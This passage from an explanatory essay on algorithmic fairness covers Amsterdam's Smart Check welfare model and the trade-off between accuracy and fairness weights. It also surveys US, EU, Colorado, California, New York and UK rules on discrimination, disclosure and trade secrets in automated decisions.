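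To meet the fairness goal, the engineers gave some training records more weight than others. In an invented example, the records contain 100 investigations of non-Western applicants, 60 of which found an error, and 100 of Western applicants, 40 of which did. The errors add up to 50 in each group if each non-Western error counts as 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83 of a case, and each Western error as 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25. The engineers would adjust the weights of correct applications in the opposite direction. A model trained on the weighted records no longer learns that errors are more common in one group. This is reasonable if past investigators looked harder at that group, but if the difference is real, it makes the model less accurate.

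In tests, the reweighting made Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications for three months, alongside its caseworkers. The model was biased again, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

One likely reason is that the engineers balanced the model using data from past investigations, and the people staff had chosen to investigate were not typical of new applicants. The pilot was also short, and when only a few dozen people in a group are wrongly flagged, chance alone can produce a noticeable gap. A longer trial would measure the gap more precisely, but a city can hardly ask people on low incomes to put up with more wrongful investigations for that purpose.

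The Participation Council, which advises the city and includes welfare recipients, had opposed the project from early on. Its members feared discrimination and doubted that the city had a problem that called for an algorithm. Engineers could respond to the fear of discrimination with a fairness measure and new weights, but not to the doubt about the system's purpose, because the city would still have been treating applicants as suspects even if it investigated every group equally.

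In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the trial. The city had defined "fair" and "effective" in advance, so it could tell that the pilot had failed. The work went back to caseworkers, whose decisions can also be biased and are harder to inspect.

The city's openness also let the journalists test for differences not mentioned in its documents. They found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city had published a definition of fairness and a list of the groups it would compare, which didn't include parents.

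## What the law allows and what it requires to be disclosed

Amsterdam chose to open Smart Check to outsiders. Other organisations might disclose only what the law requires, and the law also limits which weights they can use.

The city in the tutoring example divides its places 60/40 by accepting pupils in group A who would gain at least 0.70 and pupils in group B who would gain at least 0.60. Whether this is legal depends on who the groups are. Discrimination law covers characteristics such as race, sex, religion and age, but usually not a person's address. If A and B are two school districts, the city can generally set separate thresholds for them, unless it chose the districts as a stand-in for race. If A and B are racial groups, or boys and girls, separate thresholds are probably unlawful in the United States and legally risky in the European Union.

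### Separate thresholds in American law

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and good intentions rarely excuse it. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without sufficient justification.

In US law, a threshold that varies by race or sex is disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from treating applicants differently on similar grounds. A public body that classifies people by race must pass "strict scrutiny", the most demanding test in constitutional law. Harvard's race-conscious admissions failed that test in 2023.

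The rules on disparate impact can prohibit a practice even if it applies to everyone. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that people could do well without them. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a far higher rate than white applicants. Under Title VII, a claimant now begins by showing that a practice affects groups unequally. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the claimant wins by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

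Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. In the tutoring example, B's rate is 43% of A's at 70/30 and 67% at 60/40. Reaching 80% would take a split of about 56/44, which adds about one fewer graduate than 70/30 does. An employer who stays above four fifths to avoid lawsuits is in effect working under a fairness constraint, but the guidelines do not justify that constraint by comparing benefits.

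Wilms and Heitz connect their frontier to the legal duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives, because the frontier shows whether a decision maker could have reached its goal with less inequality. But their frontier includes rules with a separate threshold for each group, and a court can't fault an employer for refusing an illegal alternative. The best lawful rules may therefore perform worse than those on the frontier. Many courts also expect the alternative to work about as well as the existing practice, so an employer may have to reduce a disparity if it can do so at no loss, but may not have to if the loss would be substantial. The duty can move a decision maker towards the frontier, but it doesn't determine how much benefit to give up for less inequality after reaching it.

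### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law permits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, such as schools.

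Lending rules also changed on 21 July 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect. The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The bureau had already told Congress that its supervisors were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

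Title VII itself provides for disparate-impact claims, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, lenders can also still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage lender therefore has more reason to keep testing for unequal effects than a company that only finances cars. The credit rule may not last. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, reports that a lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn it, and since 2024 courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

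The same rule restricted special purpose credit programmes, the clearest legal route to group-specific lending. These programmes allowed lenders to offer loans to groups whose members would otherwise have been refused or offered worse terms. The bureau cited the Harvard ruling to support the restrictions. NCLC says the rule practically eliminates the programmes for profit-making lenders. American lenders now face less federal pressure to reduce disparities and have fewer lawful ways to reduce them through group-specific lending.

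### Indirect discrimination and positive action in Europe

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A lender discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows few exceptions. It discriminates indirectly if it applies a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A rule isn't necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the aim equally well, so European courts also consider alternatives.

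EU anti-discrimination rules on race apply to employment, education and services such as credit. The rules on sex apply to employment and services, but the directive on services excludes education. The rules on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation apply only to employment and training. National laws often go further.

Member states may also adopt "positive action" to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. Because this permission is for governments, a bank or an employer that wants to favour a group usually needs a basis in national law. The Court of Justice has limited positive action in several employment cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider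 each candidate individually and could still choose the man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified women ahead of better-qualified men.

A lower threshold for one sex resembles the Swedish rule more than the one in *Marschall*, because it applies automatically and selects some people with lower scores ahead of people with higher ones. A preference that only breaks ties would be legally safer, but it would reallocate few places, because few pupils have exactly the same predicted gain. It is uncertain how far the Court would apply these cases to loans or tutoring.

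To check for indirect discrimination, a bank needs to know each applicant's group, but EU law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for processing data to detect bias. Being allowed to test a model with such data does not allow a bank to set thresholds by ethnicity.

### Giving fairness weight without group thresholds

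Suppose A and B are racial groups, and the city lowers the threshold by 0.1 for every pupil from a low-income household instead of for everyone in B. Each group has 100 pupils. Twenty pupils in A and 60 in B come from low-income households, and household income makes no difference to how much a pupil gains. To fill 100 places, the city then sets the threshold at 0.59 for low-income pupils and 0.69 for the others.

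| Rule | Places for A / B | Graduates added |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 70 / 30 | 79.5 |
| Lower threshold for low-income pupils | 66 / 34 | 79.0 |
| Lower threshold for group B | 60 / 40 | 79.0 |

Both adjustments reduce the expected number of graduates by about 0.5, but the neutral one moves four places to group B instead of ten. It also helps poor pupils in group A, and it doesn't help the 40 better-off pupils in group B. A city that cares about poverty as well as race may accept that, but if it cares only about the gap between the groups, the neutral adjustment narrows that gap less for the same loss of graduates.

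American courts have accepted some neutral rules of this kind. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam in 2020 and reserved places for the best pupils at each local middle school, partly to admit a more diverse class. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Legality also depends on when the designer acts. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven broke the law when it threw out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. But the Court also said that an employer may consider fairness to all races while designing a test. By analogy, a bank takes less legal risk if it compares several equally accurate models before using any of them, and picks the one with the smallest disparity, than if it adjusts thresholds by race afterwards.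 Yet adjusting thresholds is the better method mathematically and the easiest for an outsider to inspect.

Training can also produce the forbidden result indirectly. In the census example, Wilms and Heitz found that a model reproduced group cut-offs without access to the protected characteristic. It is unclear whether a court would call that model neutral. The commentary on Mondaq advises lenders to look out for "proxy discrimination", in which other details stand in for a protected characteristic, so a designer can't assume that deleting the race column is enough to avoid discrimination.

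### What European law reveals

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as high-risk. Their developers must keep technical documentation that covers what the system is designed to optimise and any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. This documentation would probably have to include a penalty weight between accuracy and fairness, but it is for the authorities, not the public. It may also omit the weight if a bank buys a scoring model and sets the thresholds itself.

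An organisation using a high-risk system to make decisions about people must tell them so. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can request a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused loan applicant could learn that the bank relied on a credit score and which details lowered it, without learning what the bank was trying to maximise. Public bodies and some private organisations, such as banks that score credit, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator.

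None of these duties yet helps a refused applicant. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so people probably cannot rely on it before then.

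The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The Court explained what counts as meaningful in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not.

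If a bank used separate thresholds for different groups, its account of the principles it applied should arguably include them. An applicant could then learn that their group needed a higher score. But the ruling doesn't clearly oblige the bank to explain why it chose those thresholds, or how many loans and how much profit another choice would have produced. Loi and colleagues had objected five years earlier that an explanation of what would have changed one person's result can leave out the purpose of the whole policy.

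### Audits, notices and public records

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. The auditor divides the share of people selected in each category of sex, race and ethnicity by the share in the category with the highest rate. If the tutoring places were jobs, the published ratio for group B would be 0.67 at 60/40.

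That figure shows a result of the weight but not the weight itself. The same ratio could come from an employer who never thought about fairness and had a different pool of applicants. The audit also doesn't show how well the selected people do the job, so a reader can't tell how a higher ratio would have affected job performance. The city sets no minimum ratio. Many employers publish nothing, perhaps because they have decided their tools fall outside the law. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports from only 18.

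In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit can make an unequal policy look respectable if the audit starts after the organisation has chosen its objective. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives that person or group considered, who gains, who bears the errors, and who can contest the results. Such a record would include most of the information in the tutoring notice, although Ragnedda and Ruiu don't ask for a numerical weight.

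Colorado replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new version drops the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory impact assessments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires organisations to warn people before using an automated tool that materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields such as jobs, education, housing and lending. It exempts most decisions by hospitals, which need only give patients a general notice that they use such technology. Only the attorney general can enforce these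 duties.

The statute does not require an organisation to disclose its objective or its view of fairness. The August draft of Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require organisations to disclose the principal reasons for a decision and, if a score was among them, the score itself. In one example, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The employer discloses how much the automated score counted, but not how it weighed fairness against benefit.

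Suppose the city refuses a pupil in group A who would gain 0.68. Under the draft, the notice might give the pupil's score and the required 0.70, which would be accurate but would omit that a pupil in group B got a place with 0.62. The draft also forbids misleading notices, so the pupil could argue that the city should have mentioned the other threshold. Even a notice with both thresholds would not include how many graduates the city gave up, or why.

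The attorney general's office revised the draft on 6 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for a grace period of at least twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The office has so far promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups including EPIC want stronger rules. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine said in May that a lawsuit by the company xAI could delay the law.

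The 2024 version of a Colorado privacy rule, *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-9.03*, requires companies that profile people for important decisions to explain the logic in plain language. They must also say whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and what the outcome was.

California's new rules also start on 1 January 2027. They let a person ask for the purpose of the system, the parameters that produced the output, and the output itself (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A group threshold or a fairness weight might count as a parameter. The rules cover only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only systems that make a decision without real human involvement.

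Britain relies on public records instead of individual notices. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish each tool's rationale, context, data and risks. Government policy requires central departments to follow the standard, but it is voluntary for local councils. A department could complete the record by writing that its tool helps as many people as possible, without mentioning that it accepted a smaller total benefit to distribute that benefit more equally.

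| Rule | Who receives the information | The objective | The weight on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Authorities | Yes | Probably, as a trade-off |
| EU AI Act, individual explanation | Affected person, on request | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | Affected person, on request | Partly | Perhaps, if it changed the result |
| New York City audit | Public | No | No, only selection rates |
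| Colorado notice | Person refused | No | No, only role and reasons |
| California access right | Affected person, on request | Yes | Perhaps, as a parameter |
| UK record | Public | Yes | No specific duty |

### Trade secrets and other reasons for silence

Companies have some good reasons for keeping parts of a system secret. A competitor could copy an expensive scoring model, and applicants who knew exactly how it scored them could make their applications look stronger than they are. A bank that published its whole frontier would also reveal how much profit it expects from each kind of customer.

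These reasons apply much less to the fairness weight. Knowing that a bank gives up $20 of profit per applicant for more equal approval rates doesn't help a competitor build a better model. It doesn't help applicants cheat either, because they can't easily change their group. A public body has no competitors, and the American transplant network already publishes its weights. When a public body buys a system, the supplier may still claim secrecy, so Ragnedda and Ruiu want contracts to guarantee access to documentation and independent testing.

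Colorado lets organisations withhold trade secrets from their notices as long as they tell the person they are doing so. Its statute also protects "model weights" from disclosure to human reviewers. These are the numbers a model learns in training, not the weight its owner gives to fairness, though a company might benefit if the two were confused. The Court of Justice set a better rule in C-203/22, under which a company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

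American organisations have a further reason not to disclose their weights. If group B were a racial group, a lender that announced "we counted each dollar lent to group B as $1.17" would give regulators the direct evidence of intentional discrimination that they say they are looking for. The same lender could hide a similar preference in the training of its model and attract less attention. The transplant network can be open about its extra points partly because they go to children, past donors and patients who can accept organs from few donors, and not to any race or sex.
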